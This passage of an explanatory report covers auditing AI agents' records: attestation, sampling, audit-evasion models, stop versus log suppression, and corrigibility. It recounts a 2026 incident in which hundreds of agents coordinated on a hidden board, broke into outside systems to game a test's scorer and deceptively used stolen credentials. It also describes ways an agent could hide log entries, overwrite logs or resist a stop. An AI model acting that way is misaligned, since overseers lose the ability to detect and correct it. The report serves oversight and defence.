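A successful replay isn't evidence that the named model wrote the stored replies. If the operator put a false reply in the file before signing it, the replay would repeat it. Recomputation would instead run the recorded prompt through the model again and get a different answer. Seyedkazemi Ardebili has specified a way for outsiders to verify the files with standard tools, but no independent verifier has tried it yet.

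### Dependence on chip makers and physical security

An attestation report's signature is only as trustworthy as the company that made the processor. AMD and Intel back TRACE and also make processors whose signatures it relies on. Imran Siddique of OPAQUE says that under the Linux Foundation "no single company gets to define what counts as proof". Neutral governance can settle the format of the record, but the signing keys still belong to the chip makers.

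Cankaya doubts that rival states would ever accept this. He cites research showing that sabotage during a chip's manufacture can be nearly impossible to detect, and advises against trying to build a complex chip that both sides trust. He proposes having machines from separate suppliers check one another, so that an attacker would have to corrupt all of them in the same way. The problem is much easier for a firm and its client, who may distrust each other without having any reason to think that AMD would help either one cheat.

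Researchers have also defeated the protections of current processors when they had physical access to the machines. Bodea and colleagues exclude physical attacks from the threats that Omega addresses, and Cankaya relies on guards and inspections. A firm that runs the agent on its own servers always has physical access to them, so its client would get more assurance from attestation if an unrelated company hosted the machine.

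Cankaya expects operators and governments to accept a system of guards and taps only if it costs less than 10% as much as the hardware it monitors, and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has yet built the whole system to see whether it can meet that target. An ordinary firm is unlikely to install taps for one email agent, so recomputation makes more sense for the company that hosts the model.

### Zero-knowledge proofs of a model's computation

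A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need for both trusted chips and guarded rooms for repeating the work. It shows a verifier that a particular computation on some data produced a given output, without revealing the data. A model's owner could prove that the model's committed weights turned a given prompt into a given reply while keeping the weights secret. In most such systems, the verifier still learns the model's architecture, such as its number of layers.

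Producing the proof takes far more computation than running the model. zkLLM, a 2024 system cited by Cankaya, needed 803 seconds on one GPU to prove one pass over 2,048 tokens (words or parts of words) by a model with 13 billion parameters. ZKML, a more general system, took about an hour on 128 processor cores to prove the output of a model less than a hundredth the size.

Cankaya replies that a verifier needs proofs only for a random sample. At zkLLM's speed, one GPU can produce about 108 proofs a day, so 100 GPUs out of a fleet of 200,000 could produce nearly 11,000. For a model a hundred times larger, each proof would take about ten times as long to produce, if the trend in zkLLM's results on smaller models continues that far.

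Rounding is a harder obstacle than speed. These proofs use whole numbers, so they verify a close approximation of the GPU's computation, and the outputs may differ slightly. Matching the GPU exactly would require emulating its rounding inside the proof, which would take more computation. Cankaya describes this as an open problem. In the meantime, a statistical test can indicate whether the declared model probably produced a reply, but it could miss some deviations by a dishonest operator that exact recomputation would catch.

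## What can an external administrator or auditor establish?

Receipts, witnesses and attestation all produce evidence that someone has to store, hand over and judge. An operator who controls those steps can let damaging records expire or choose which files an auditor sees. An external administrator, who keeps the record but can't direct the agent, can establish what arrived, when it arrived and who has opened or deleted it since. An auditor can establish whether the records support a stated claim, but neither the administrator nor the auditor can supply a record that was never made.

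### Dividing the powers over the record

Suppose the firm runs its email agent, an archiving company acts as external administrator, and the firm's client chooses the auditor. One workable division of powers follows.

| Power | Operator | External administrator | Auditor | Combination that destroys independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Running the agent | Yes | No | No | Running the agent and judging it |
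| Writing records | The agent's log | A log of every access and deletion | Notes on the audit | Running the agent and being the only writer |
| Storing records | A working copy | The copy used in audits | A copy of what it tested | Running the agent and holding the only copy |
| Setting retention | May lengthen it | Applies the agreed period | States the period a claim needs | Running the agent and being able to shorten the period |
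| Receiving alarms | Yes, to make repairs | Yes, directly | Sees the history | Running the agent and being the only one alerted |
| Granting access | To its own staff | To others, under agreed rules | No | Running the agent and choosing what the auditor sees |
| Judging claims | No | No | Yes | Keeping the records and judging whether they are intact |

These powers have little practical value if the operator can dismiss the administrator at any time, so the contract should require the client's consent to any change of administrator. The administrator could also misbehave, for example by altering old entries. Comparing the log with the operator's working copy and a checkpoint held by a witness would reveal such alterations.

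Independence also comes in degrees. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (Ghanem and Al-Bander, 2026) grades an audit from 0 to 3 on three scales. One scale covers the AI tools the auditor uses, since a model is likely to miss the same things as an agent built on it.

| Grade | Who controls the auditor | The auditor's AI tools | The evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | The agent or its operators | Same model, safeguards and hosting as the agent | The agent's own account |
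| 1 | Another team in the same reporting line | Different version, some shared components | Logs that the provider controls |
| 2 | A separate organisation that the audited party pays | Different model family, vendor and tools | Signed records in a witnessed log |
| 3 | An auditor whom a third party appoints and pays, with enforceable access | No shared learned components, or fixed rules that anyone can re-run, and a separate route to the data | Records made inside attested hardware |

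The audit's overall grade is its lowest score on the three scales. If an auditor appointed by a regulator used the operator's own model to read the agent's own account, the audit would score 0. The rule is deliberately pessimistic, and Ghanem and Al-Bander concede that it assumes a 2 on one scale is comparable to a 2 on another.

### An audit in order

An audit of the firm's March claim, that every external email with an attachment had prior permission, would run as follows.

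1. **Fix the claim.** The parties settle the claim's wording and the decision rule before anyone sees a result. Ghanem and Al-Bander also start with an inventory of the agent's identities, tools and permissions. Without one, the auditor might never learn that the agent could use a second email account.
2. **Obtain records from several writers.** The auditor collects the logs of the agent, the authorisation server and the mail gateway directly from the people who keep them, and adds a record from another organisation if the client distrusts the whole firm.
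3. **Test their integrity.** The auditor verifies the signatures and hash chains, and checks the log against a checkpoint that witnesses signed in March.
4. **Reconcile them.** The auditor matches every entry in both directions. An article in Fortune (2026) recommends tying the shared task reference to the user's approved rule in a signed authorisation, because the reference confers no authority by itself.
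5. **Sample.** Software can match every email, but some checks need a person. The auditor might open a few attachments, or phone a few employees to ask whether they gave the approvals logged under their names.
6. **Report gaps.** The auditor lists lost or unreadable records and the emails they leave undecided. Ghanem and Al-Bander want a named person, never an AI system, to sign the opinion.

In the second step, the auditor should also ask what each record covers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a company that hashed the content of 3,413 public internet addresses. At 74 of them, its software stopped reading at its limit of 8,388,608 bytes. Each hash was correct for the part the software read, but no signature or witness would have revealed that the rest might be missing. Ghanem and Al-Bander therefore want each important record to state whether the reading finished, what population the record came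 from and what the writer left out.

### Six days at OpenAI

The investigation of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face is a detailed public example of outsiders reading an AI company's action records. The team consisted of Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra of METR and Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research. They spent six days on OpenAI's premises, over three visits between 29 July and 16 August. METR took no payment, but the team used about $400,000 worth of free computing credits.

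The two sides agreed on seven questions, covering which models took part, their instructions, the order of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and whether the test contributed. OpenAI added the last question and set the period to be examined, 26 June to 13 July. Everything else was out of scope, including whether OpenAI's safeguards worked, how far the break-in went, and how well the company investigated it.

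Wijk and colleagues relied mainly on a copy of the hidden message board where the agents coordinated, which contained more than 70,000 messages and files, and on about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' private reasoning. Many of the transcripts were millions of tokens long. The team also interviewed nine OpenAI researchers. It could not search OpenAI's systems directly and had to ask for each dataset.

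The repeat visits mattered because the first data were unsuitable for some questions. For the first two visits, OpenAI had picked about 285 transcripts by searching for signs of the intrusion, which tends to leave out agents that used the message board without attacking anyone. After the team noted the gaps in a draft, OpenAI supplied 1,196 transcripts (some of which the team already had) chosen by a simple search for use of the board.

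To test how complete this set was, the team drew 100 messages at random from the board and looked for the action that wrote each one. It concluded that the agents in its set had written well over 95% of the messages, and that the transcripts contained slightly over 90% of the agents' activity on the board. This is the accountant's test for completeness, with the board serving as the second record. It is weaker than comparing records held by different organisations, because both records came from OpenAI.

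### What the access added, and what it could not confirm

Hugging Face could establish from its own servers that an attack had occurred, but not why. The investigators read the agents' reasoning and found that roughly 1,200 agents had used the board and about 700 had joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked. The agents recognised that the attack was outside their task. Of the 533 agents already active on the board when the attack began, more than 90% soon joined.

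Some of the investigators' conclusions depend on trusting OpenAI. OpenAI attested that the transcripts were unredacted, and the team noticed nothing to suggest otherwise. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held it. The team found no successful deletion but could not rule one out. The team also could not question the main model, because OpenAI had shut it down and barred researchers from using it. The team did not see OpenAI's own report before it was published and was not asked to check it.

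There was so much data that the investigators had to rely on AI agents to read most of it. These agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, an OpenAI model that also ran about 5% of the agents involved in the attack. One overlooked a large amount of data while preparing a chart, and another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third wrote a summary that didn't make clear that an agent had acted deceptively when it used stolen credentials to submit malicious code under a harmless description. The investigators didn't see their AI analysts lie deliberately, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

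On Ghanem and Al-Bander's scales, the evidence would score 1, since OpenAI controlled the logs. The AI analysis would score 0 for the attackers that ran on Sol and at most 1 for the others. The investigators' own spot checks are worth more, but they couldn't read enough by hand to replace the AI analysis. The investigators' findings are good evidence about the broad course of the attack but weaker evidence about any single agent.

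### How much a sample can catch

Sampling works well against frequent violations and badly against rare ones. Suppose an auditor checks each action with probability *p*, and the agent commits *m* violations. The auditor misses any one violation with probability 1 − *p*. If the selections are independent, the auditor misses all of them with probability (1 − *p*)ᵐ, so the chance of catching at least one is:

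1 − (1 − *p*)ᵐ

At a sampling rate of 1%, the auditor has a 63% chance of catching at least one of 100 violations, because 0.99¹⁰⁰ is about 0.37. If there is only one violation, the chance of catching it is 1%.

| Share of actions checked | 1 violation | 10 violations | 100 violations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 63% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 99% |
| 10% | 10% | 65% | over 99.9% |

Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which models had broken into real systems, according to a newsletter by Holistic AI (2026), a company that sells AI governance software. If each incident was one run, a random 1% sample would have had a 3% chance of including at least one of them. For a 95% chance, Anthropic would have had to review about 63% of the runs, or some 89,000.

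The UK AI Security Institute, by contrast, found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs. A 10% sample of those runs would have had a 65% chance of including at least one affected run. The formula should use the 10 affected runs rather than the 19 actions, which would give 86%, because a sample of runs includes either all of a run's actions or none of them.

The formula also assumes that the auditor recognises every violation it reads. If it recognises only half, the effective sampling rate halves. At the 49% detection rate of the best AI model in Dai and colleagues' test, an auditor reading a 1% sample would catch at least one of 100 violations 39% of the time instead of 63%. An unlogged action can't enter the sample, so the auditor of the March claim should draw emails from the gateway's log rather than the agent's.

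A single confidential document sent to a journalist may matter more to the firm than a hundred formatting errors, so it makes sense to check every email that carries a confidential file or goes to a new recipient, and to sample the rest. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* (2026) tests a similar idea, in which an AI model audits a trace only when a preliminary check triggers it. In two simulated systems, this method found the same harmful actions as a full audit while processing 82% and 86% less text. However, the harmless runs contained no legitimate sensitive operations, so the preliminary check might trigger more often in a real office.

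### Gans and Holden's model of audits and concealment

An audit can also deter violations, even if it would catch few of them. Gans and Holden model this effect in a National Bureau of Economic Research working paper of October 2026. As Market Business News describes the model, a provider sets an agent's objective and decides when to inspect its actions. The agent can follow an authorised path or take an unauthorised one, and can spend effort making the unauthorised action harder to detect.

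In this simplified example with invented numbers, more frequent audits can deter one agent and lead another to hide its violation. One agent gains 5 from a violation and the other gains 8. The penalty is 100 if an audit finds the violation. Hiding the violation reduces the gain by 4 and cuts the chance that an audit finds the evidence from 100% to 20%.

| Audit rate | Agent's gain | Payoff if open | Payoff if hidden | What the agent does |
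|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 5 | 5 − 4 = 1 | 5 − 4 − 0.8 = 0.2 | Violates openly |
| 4% | 8 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 8 − 4 − 0.8 = 3.2 | Violates openly |
| 10% | 5 | 5 − 10 = −5 | 5 − 4 − 2 = −1 | Complies |
| 10% | 8 | 8 − 10 = −2 | 8 − 4 − 2 = 2 | Violates and hides it |

Raising the audit rate halves the number of violations, but expected detections fall by three-quarters, from 0.08 to 0.02, because the remaining violation is hidden. An operator who looked only at detections would overestimate the improvement.

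The example also illustrates the three conditions under which rare random audits can deter every agent: evidence survives, the agent can't predict which actions will be audited, and its objective includes large enough penalties. An audit rate of 1% deters both agents if the penalty exceeds 2,000. If hiding destroyed all the evidence, the second agent would gain 4 from a hidden violation whatever the penalty. If it knew that a particular action wouldn't be audited, it could break the rule openly and keep all 8.

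The first condition is a reason to keep records where the agent can't reach them. *Mean field games as a tool for AI safety* (2026), which models the July attack, adds that agents have strong reason to attack an audit that they expect and can reach. The agents in that attack wrongly expected a check of their transcripts because the published version of the test included one.

An auditor can more easily make its checks unpredictable. *Incentive-Responsive Agents* (2026) describes a scheduler that spends a fixed budget on the most informative checks and adds randomness, on the grounds that an agent gaming the system can ignore a predictable audit. Du and Xue's study of a digital art platform offers a human parallel. Compulsory disclosure at first deterred creators from evading its labels, but evasion rose again after the platform introduced automatic detection with predictable rules.

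The penalty condition is the hardest for an ordinary firm to meet. A firm that rents an agent usually can't change the objective the developer trained into it, and a fine in the vendor's contract affects the vendor, not the agent directly. Experimental evidence on whether agents respond to the threat of an audit is mixed. *Pressure, Context, and Machine Self-Control* (2026) gave agents coding tasks on which they could cheat and recorded every action in a log the agents could not reach. Warning of a review deterred cheating in one of the registered models, while stating a rule against cheating deterred it in all of them. A rule was not enough in the July attack, where the agents' instructions made clear which method they had to use and the agents worked hard to get around that requirement.

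Gans and Holden also consider an impossible task for which the agent gets credit only if it finishes. Cheating can then look better than stopping, and giving credit for recognising that the task is impossible reduces the temptation to cheat. This fits the July case, since the test's designers estimated that the required method could not break into 30% to 40% of its targets.

### The September 2026 commitments

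Anthropic committed in September 2026 to embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company, and OpenAI's chief executive pledged to do the same. These pledges don't show that any evaluator has started work. How useful the evaluators would be for checking agents' actions would depend on terms like those Wijk and colleagues had to negotiate, such as whether evaluators can search logs themselves and who decides what they may publish.

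The White House Accord on Super Intelligence followed on 29 September. President Trump and the leaders of Google, Meta, Nvidia, Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI signed the accord, which Mascellino (2026) describes as voluntary in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. They agreed to four layers of oversight: internal controls, an internal team to check them, an external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. The external auditor or evaluator is to assess "whether the controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended", according to the text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026).

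That task doesn't include a right to read action records. Without those records, an auditor could hardly test whether detection works, but a company could argue that policy documents and staff interviews are enough. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that the accord fits on a single page. The accord also names no common auditor or testing method (Kumari, *US AI accord*), so six companies could commission six audits that nobody can compare.

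Officials have since met the companies and set a deadline for the external auditor, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*. This suggests that at least part of the auditing commitment had not yet been carried out.

### Conflicts of interest, secrecy and capacity

Ghanem and Al-Bander observe that companies pay for most outside audits of their own algorithms, so the auditor has the same conflict of interest as a witness paid by the operator. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, asks who will audit the auditors under the White House accord. She has an interest of her own, because her company sells accredited AI assessments.

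Refusing payment reduces an auditor's conflict of interest but doesn't remove it. Wijk and colleagues acknowledge that METR depends on good relations with AI companies. They worried that a harsh report might discourage companies from inviting outsiders in after future incidents, and this worry influenced some of their decisions about drafting and redaction, although they stand by their conclusions. An auditor would be less exposed to this pressure if the client or an insurer appointed and paid them, and if they had a contractual right to the records. But the client may want the audit to find fault, so the decision rule still has to be settled in advance.

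Companies also have legitimate reasons to keep records secret, since a transcript can contain trade secrets, customers' files or working methods of attack. OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the July report except the broad scope and terms of the engagement. It also limited the report to thirty verbatim excerpts from the agents' reasoning, while the team's private report had more than a hundred. In return, the investigators could publish a statement on whether OpenAI had removed anything important to their conclusions. They wrote that, except where noted, it had not. Readers still can't check the redacted passages, but under these terms the auditor is free to tell them if the operator removes an important finding.

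Limited review capacity may be the hardest of these problems, because agents produce records faster than people can read them. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that when several agents share a task, no single log contains the whole chain of reasoning, so a reviewer has to piece it together.

AI reviewers can read more, but people have to spend time checking their false alarms. Suppose 10 of 10,000 emails break the rules, and an AI reviewer matches the rates of Dai and colleagues' best model on altered records, flagging 49% of violations and 5% of legitimate emails. It would flag about 5 violations and 500 legitimate emails, so a person would read roughly 100 flagged emails for each violation found. Jin, Sokol and Wagman (2026), in *Adaptive Enforcement with AI-Augmented Monitoring*, conclude from an economic model of regulators that partial investment in AI monitoring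 can cause congestion instead of deterrence. They argue that when human review is scarce, the false alarm rate matters as much as how intensively the AI looks for violations.

Adding more AI reviewers helps less than it seems, because they tend to make the same mistakes. If *n* reviewers' errors have a correlation of ρ, they are worth only

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

independent reviewers. Ghanem and Al-Bander cite a study in which nine AI judges from seven model families carried roughly two independent votes, which implies a correlation of about 0.44. At that level, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth fewer than three. The judges in that study were scoring generated text, so the figure for audits could differ.

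AI reviewers may also refuse to read harmful material. *Efficient Auditing of Adversarial AI Agent Behavior from Agent Traces* recommends that a deployed system treat a refusal as a failed check, because an attacker could otherwise avoid review by planting text that triggers a refusal. In the July investigation, OpenAI's filters for hacking content at first interfered with the analysis, and the team needed OpenAI to switch them off.

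Fixed rules avoid some of these difficulties. For the March claim, a short program can compare recipients, hashes and times in all three logs, and anyone with the logs can re-run it. People can then review the few emails that don't match and a random sample of those that do.

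## How does an owner's stop differ from a system suppressing its monitoring?

An owner's stop is an authorised order that ends or pauses the agent's actions. Suppression is an unauthorised act by the system that prevents, alters or removes the record of its actions, while it acts or afterwards. Either can leave the agent's own log with no further entries for an auditor to compare. If the email agent's entries end at 14:00 on a working day, the owner may have stopped the agent, or the agent may have carried on without recording anything.

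### Five tests

| Question | Stop | Suppression |
|---|---|---|
| Who decided? | The owner, or someone the owner appointed | The system |
| By what authority? | An order signed with a key that the contract lists | None, or a permission meant for something else |
| What ends? | The actions | The record |
| Do earlier records survive? | Yes | Perhaps not |
| Are others told? | Yes, everyone the contract names | No, or they get a false reason |

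Any one of these tests can mislead. Knowing who decided isn't enough, because an agent may properly pause itself when its instructions are unclear, and an owner may decide to hide something. A thief with the owner's key can sign a valid order. An agent that deletes its log and then shuts down also stops acting. A system can leave earlier records intact and merely stop adding new ones. A false notice of "planned maintenance" is easy to send, and a crash sends no notice.

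The answers are more reliable when they come from different parties. The owner can confirm the order, the mail gateway can show whether emails continued, and the external administrator can check whether old entries still match its copy. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* warns that people with privileged access to a system may inhibit audits of their own activity or modify the records. An agent with administrator rights could do the same when its actions are audited.

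### Heartbeats and the meaning of silence

A log that holds only actions does not show whether a gap means that the system was inactive or that logging had failed. A heartbeat is a signed entry that the logging software sends at fixed intervals even when nothing has happened, so the administrator knows to investigate if one is missing. Each heartbeat should include the number of log entries so far and the latest hash, so that the administrator can check that it has received every entry. It should also repeat a random number that the administrator has just sent, which prevents the software from signing heartbeats in advance.

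The gateway needs heartbeats too. Without them, an auditor can't tell whether an empty log means that no emails went through the gateway or that the gateway was broken.

The administrator has to choose how many missing heartbeats justify an alarm. With one heartbeat a minute and a 0.1% chance of losing each, an alarm set to sound after one loss would give about 1.4 false alarms a day. Requiring two losses in a row would reduce that to about one every two years if losses were independent, but real network faults last for minutes at a time, so the true rate would be higher. Each extra heartbeat the administrator waits for leaves the agent unmonitored for another minute.

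Heartbeats reveal a recorder that has gone quiet, but a harness that leaves out one email can keep sending them on time.

### A stop, minute by minute

In this invented example, the agent's logging software and the gateway each send the administrator a heartbeat every minute.

| Time | What reaches the administrator | What it may infer |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Heartbeats from both; the agent's log has 412 entries | Both recorders are running |
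| 14:01 | A stop order, signed at 14:00:50 with the key of the firm's security officer | Someone with that key wants the agent stopped, but it may still be running |
| 14:02 | Gateway entries for an email from the agent at 14:01:12 and the cancellation of its credentials at 14:01:20 | The agent can no longer send through the gateway; the email left before the order took effect, so it isn't evidence of defiance |
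| 14:03 | A final log entry that names the order, and a closing checkpoint for 415 entries that witnesses have signed | Nobody can now change those entries undetected |
| 14:04 | A heartbeat from the gateway but none from the agent | The silence is what the order would produce |
| 15:00 | An hour of gateway heartbeats, no later emails, and no activity under the agent's accounts at the outside services it uses | The stop worked on every route that someone records |

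Someone other than the officer may still have used the key, and the agent could have acted by a route that nobody records. The administrator also can't tell why the officer gave the order. An officer who had just learned of an embarrassing email might have wanted to prevent another one, or to halt the agent before anyone examined it, but the 415 entries survive in either case.

### Missing heartbeats while emails continue

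The second example begins in the same way, but no stop order arrives.

| Time | What reaches the administrator | What it may infer |
|---|---|---|
| 14:00 | Heartbeats from both; the agent's log has 412 entries | Both recorders are running |
| 14:01 | A heartbeat from the gateway but none from the agent | Almost nothing, since one heartbeat may be late |
| 14:02 | A second heartbeat is missing; the gateway logs an email from the agent's account at 14:01:40 | The agent may be acting unrecorded, an employee may be sharing the account, or the email may have been waiting in a queue |
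| 14:03 | A third heartbeat is missing; the gateway accepts two new emails sent with a credential that only the agent's machine holds | The machine is still sending, which rules out a completed stop or a total crash; a logging fault, a broken connection and suppression all remain possible |
| 14:04 | The gateway reports that it has paused the agent's sending | No more emails can leave by this route, whatever the cause |
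| 14:20 | The agent's log returns, with entries for the missing period | This depends on what the entries contain |

The administrator can't direct the agent, so at 14:03 it can only alert the owner. The pause at 14:04 happens because the owner agreed in advance that the gateway would hold the agent's emails after three missing heartbeats.

When the log is available again, the administrator compares it with the gateway's three emails. If all three appear in the log and the new entries extend the last witnessed checkpoint, the most likely explanation is a broken connection, although the harness could have written the entries afterwards. If the emails are missing from the log, it is incomplete, but a crashed recorder would also have missed them. If the old entries no longer match the checkpoint but still form a valid chain with valid signatures, they have been rewritten, because disk damage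 can't produce a consistent forgery. The agent, an intruder or the operator's staff could have done it.

Suppression may be unlikely even in this second case. Suppose innocent faults silence the recorder once in 1,000 hours and the agent suppresses it once in 100,000 hours, so an innocent cause is 100 times as likely. If half of innocent faults leave the agent able to send email, the continuing emails reduce the odds to 50 to 1, or about a 2% chance of suppression. That may justify pausing an email agent for ten minutes, but it would be a poor basis for accusing anyone. If the returned log then lacks the three emails, and this happens after 5% of such faults and 90% of suppressions, the chance rises to about 26%. These rates are invented, and nobody has published real ones for deployed agents.

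### Hard cases

| Case | Does the agent keep acting? | Useful evidence | Classification |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash | No | An abrupt end to both entries and emails, then a restart entry | Neither |
| Network failure | Perhaps | A backlog that extends the last checkpoint and matches the gateway's log | Neither, unless the system cut the connection |
| Full disk | Perhaps | Earlier storage warnings | Neither, unless the system filled the disk to avoid recording |
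| Maintenance | It shouldn't | A signed notice, sent beforehand, with an end time | A stop, if the agent is paused |
| Owner turns off logging | Yes | A signed order, with emails continuing at the gateway | Authorised but unmonitored operation |
| Owner tells the agent to delete its log | Perhaps | The instruction, in a copy the agent can't reach | Destruction of records by the owner |
| Agent uses the owner's credentials | Perhaps | Which device signed, and whether the owner confirms the order | Suppression, if the agent used them to hide its actions |
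| Agent refuses a stop to preserve evidence | Yes | Actions after the order took effect | A failed stop |

A disk may fill up because an agent is deliberately overwriting its log. NIST lists overwriting the oldest records as one possible response when storage runs out, so an agent could erase an old entry by writing thousands of trivial new ones, without using a delete command. Frequent transfers to the administrator's storage prevent this, and limiting how many entries the agent can write per minute makes the attempt easier to notice.

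An owner who turns off logging but leaves the agent running has not stopped the agent. This isn't suppression as defined here either, because the owner has authority over the agent. But that authority doesn't cover a record the owner has promised to a client. The contract can make this explicit by letting the owner stop the agent without the client's consent but requiring that consent to turn off logging.

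An agent that always follows its owner would obey the order to delete the log, and the client would lose the evidence. Training the agent to refuse would make the client's protection depend on the agent's judgement. Keeping a copy where neither the agent nor the owner can delete it is safer. NIST's control AU-9, on protecting audit information, has an optional measure that requires two authorised people to approve a deletion. If the record is meant to protect someone other than the owner, at least one of those two people should not work for the owner.

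Stolen or borrowed credentials are harder to deal with because every signature is valid. An agent might find a password in a document folder it reads, or it might run inside the owner's signed-in session. The firm can keep the key for stop orders on a separate device and require a phone call before anyone reduces logging. It shouldn't require a call before a stop, because a false stop order usually wastes some working time, while a false order to turn off logging can hide everything that follows.

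In the last case, the agent may be right that stopping it would deprive investigators of evidence, as happened when OpenAI shut down the main model behind the July 2026 attack. But if saving evidence were an accepted reason to refuse a stop, any agent could give that reason. The operator can instead save a copy of the agent's memory and files without letting the agent run. The harness may take a few seconds to write a closing entry, provided the gateway has already cancelled the credentials.

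### A stop should not wait for the log

The gateway can reasonably wait for witnesses to sign the log entry before it sends a confidential email, but it must carry out a stop before logging it. If the gateway needed a log entry or a witness's signature before it could cancel the agent's credentials, a network failure would keep the agent running, and an agent or intruder could prevent a stop by breaking the log.

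The gateway should therefore cancel the credentials as soon as it verifies the order, and record the stop afterwards. To preserve a record, the owner's device can keep the signed order, the gateway can store its own entry until the log is available again, and the administrator can receive a notice by another route. The order must also reach outside services. Some accept a permission until it expires without checking whether anyone has cancelled it, so permissions that last minutes are safer than ones that last days.

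Under Article 14 of the EU AI Act, the people assigned to oversee a high-risk AI system must be able to interrupt it "through a 'stop' button or a similar procedure", according to the European Commission's *Article 14* page. The system must then halt in a safe state. This requirement applies "as appropriate and proportionate", and the provider may build the measure in or leave it for the deployer to implement. As Zhao notes, these duties start in December 2027 for some uses and August 2028 for certain products, and whether an agent is high-risk depends on its use.

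The article doesn't require a record of the stop order or specify who may turn off logging. A button that halted the agent and erased its log could satisfy the wording about stopping, although it would undermine the separate duty to log events.

The requirement for a safe state matters because an immediate halt can leave work half done. If the agent has sent a corrected contract to two of three parties, stopping it leaves the third with the wrong version. The stop should still take effect, and the closing entry should list unfinished tasks so that a person can finish them. Emails that have already arrived can't be recalled. Public documents seldom explain how to interrupt agents or recover from their mistakes. Of the 63 that Shi and DiFranzo reviewed, only 6 clearly showed where someone could intervene before an action, and 2 clearly showed how to recover from a wrong one.

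### Halt or continue when logging fails?

Logging can also fail without anyone ordering it to stop. When this happens, NIST's control AU-5 requires an organisation to alert chosen staff within a set time and take any further action the organisation has specified. These actions can include shutting down the system, overwriting old records and creating no new ones. The organisation may also choose to do no more than send the alert.

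An optional addition, AU-5(4), requires a full shutdown, a partial shutdown or reduced operation when logging fails, unless a backup log exists. CSF Tools' *AU-5* lists the basic alert in NIST's standard control sets for low-, moderate- and high-impact systems, but lists AU-5(4) in none of them. An operator can therefore follow the strictest set and still let an agent act unrecorded. This default reflects concern for continuity, as NIST says that a logging failure may not be severe enough to justify shutting down a system that supports an organisation's core work.

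If a hospital agent that warns doctors about urgent laboratory results halts whenever it can't write to its log, a full disk could delay treatment. An attacker could also disable the service just by breaking the log. But if the agent keeps running without a log, nobody may be able to reconstruct a wrong dose or a missed warning later. The agent could also break the log deliberately to hide what it does next.

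The choice can differ from one action to another, even for the same agent. The following defaults are examples, not established hospital practice.

| Task | Cost of halting | Cost of continuing unrecorded | Reasonable default |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emailing confidential files outside the firm | A delay | A leak that nobody can trace | Halt |
| Summarising a folder for staff | A small delay | Usually small | Continue and record locally |
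| Warning a doctor of a dangerous test result | A patient may go untreated | Nobody can reconstruct a false or missed warning | Continue with a backup log |
| Changing a drug dose | Treatment may be late | A wrong dose with no explanation | Hand the decision to a clinician |

NIST allows a backup log to cover only part of what the main log does, since it may be needed only until the main log is repaired. For the email agent, the gateway's list of recipients, times and attachment hashes would be enough to investigate a leak, even without the agent's reasoning. A backup on the same disk or network connection as the main log would probably fail with it.

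NIST makes a similar exception to its two-person rule when public or environmental safety requires an immediate response. The exception is sensible for stopping a dangerous machine, but it is a weaker justification for deleting records, which an emergency seldom requires.

### Would an agent have a reason to resist?

The gateway can enforce a stop whatever the agent's goals, but an agent with no reason to work around the stop would be safer. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues call a system corrigible if it cooperates with correction by its creators (*Corrigibility*, 2015). Such a system must tolerate attempts to alter it or turn it off, and must not manipulate or deceive its programmers. It should tend to repair broken safety measures or at least report them, so a corrigible agent that noticed its log had failed would report the failure. It must also preserve the programmers' ability to correct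 it, including when it creates other agents.

The philosopher Thornley reduces the narrower "shutdown problem" to three requirements. The agent must shut down when someone presses the shutdown button, must not try to cause or prevent the press, and must otherwise pursue its goals competently.

A small example shows why this is difficult. Suppose an agent gets a value of 10 if it finishes its task, and there is a 50% chance that its owner will read the log and stop it. The agent can reduce that chance to 10% by hiding an entry, or raise it to 90% by misbehaving openly. Either action lowers the total value it gets by 1. Its designers choose the value *s* that it gets from shutting down.

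| What the agent does | Expected value | *s* = 0 | *s* = 10 | *s* = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the log alone | 0.5 × 10 + 0.5*s* | **5** | **10** | 15 |
| Hides an entry | 0.9 × 9 + 0.1*s* | 8.1 | 9.1 | 10.1 |
| Provokes a stop | 0.1 × 9 + 0.9*s* | 0.9 | 9.9 | 18.9 |

The agent does best by hiding the entry if *s* is below 7.75, and by provoking a stop if *s* is above 10.25. Soares and colleagues prove both results in general form, and warn that an agent that values shutdown too highly might deliberately cause harm to get someone to press the button. In their simple model, the designers can avoid both problems by setting *s* equal to the best value available without a stop, which is 10 here.

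Giving an agent the same value for being stopped as for continuing makes it indifferent to being stopped, so it has no reason to keep the stop function working. The designers would also have to know the value of continuing, which is unrealistic for an agent with open-ended tasks. Soares and colleagues found no solution that met all their requirements. They also advise against simply adding penalties for bad behaviour, because the agent would have a reason to search for methods that the penalties don't cover. For instance, an agent penalised for deleting log entries might never write them.

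*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead models an agent that tries to serve its owner but is unsure what the owner wants. The agent can act at once, switch itself off, or propose an action and let the owner decide. Suppose the agent thinks an email has a 70% chance of being worth 10 to its owner and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Sending it at once has an expected value of 4. If the owner always judges correctly, asking first has an expected value of 7, because the owner would block the email if it were bad.

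Real owners make mistakes. If the owner judges correctly with probability *q*, whether the email is good or bad, asking is worth:

7*q* − 3(1 − *q*) = 10*q* − 3

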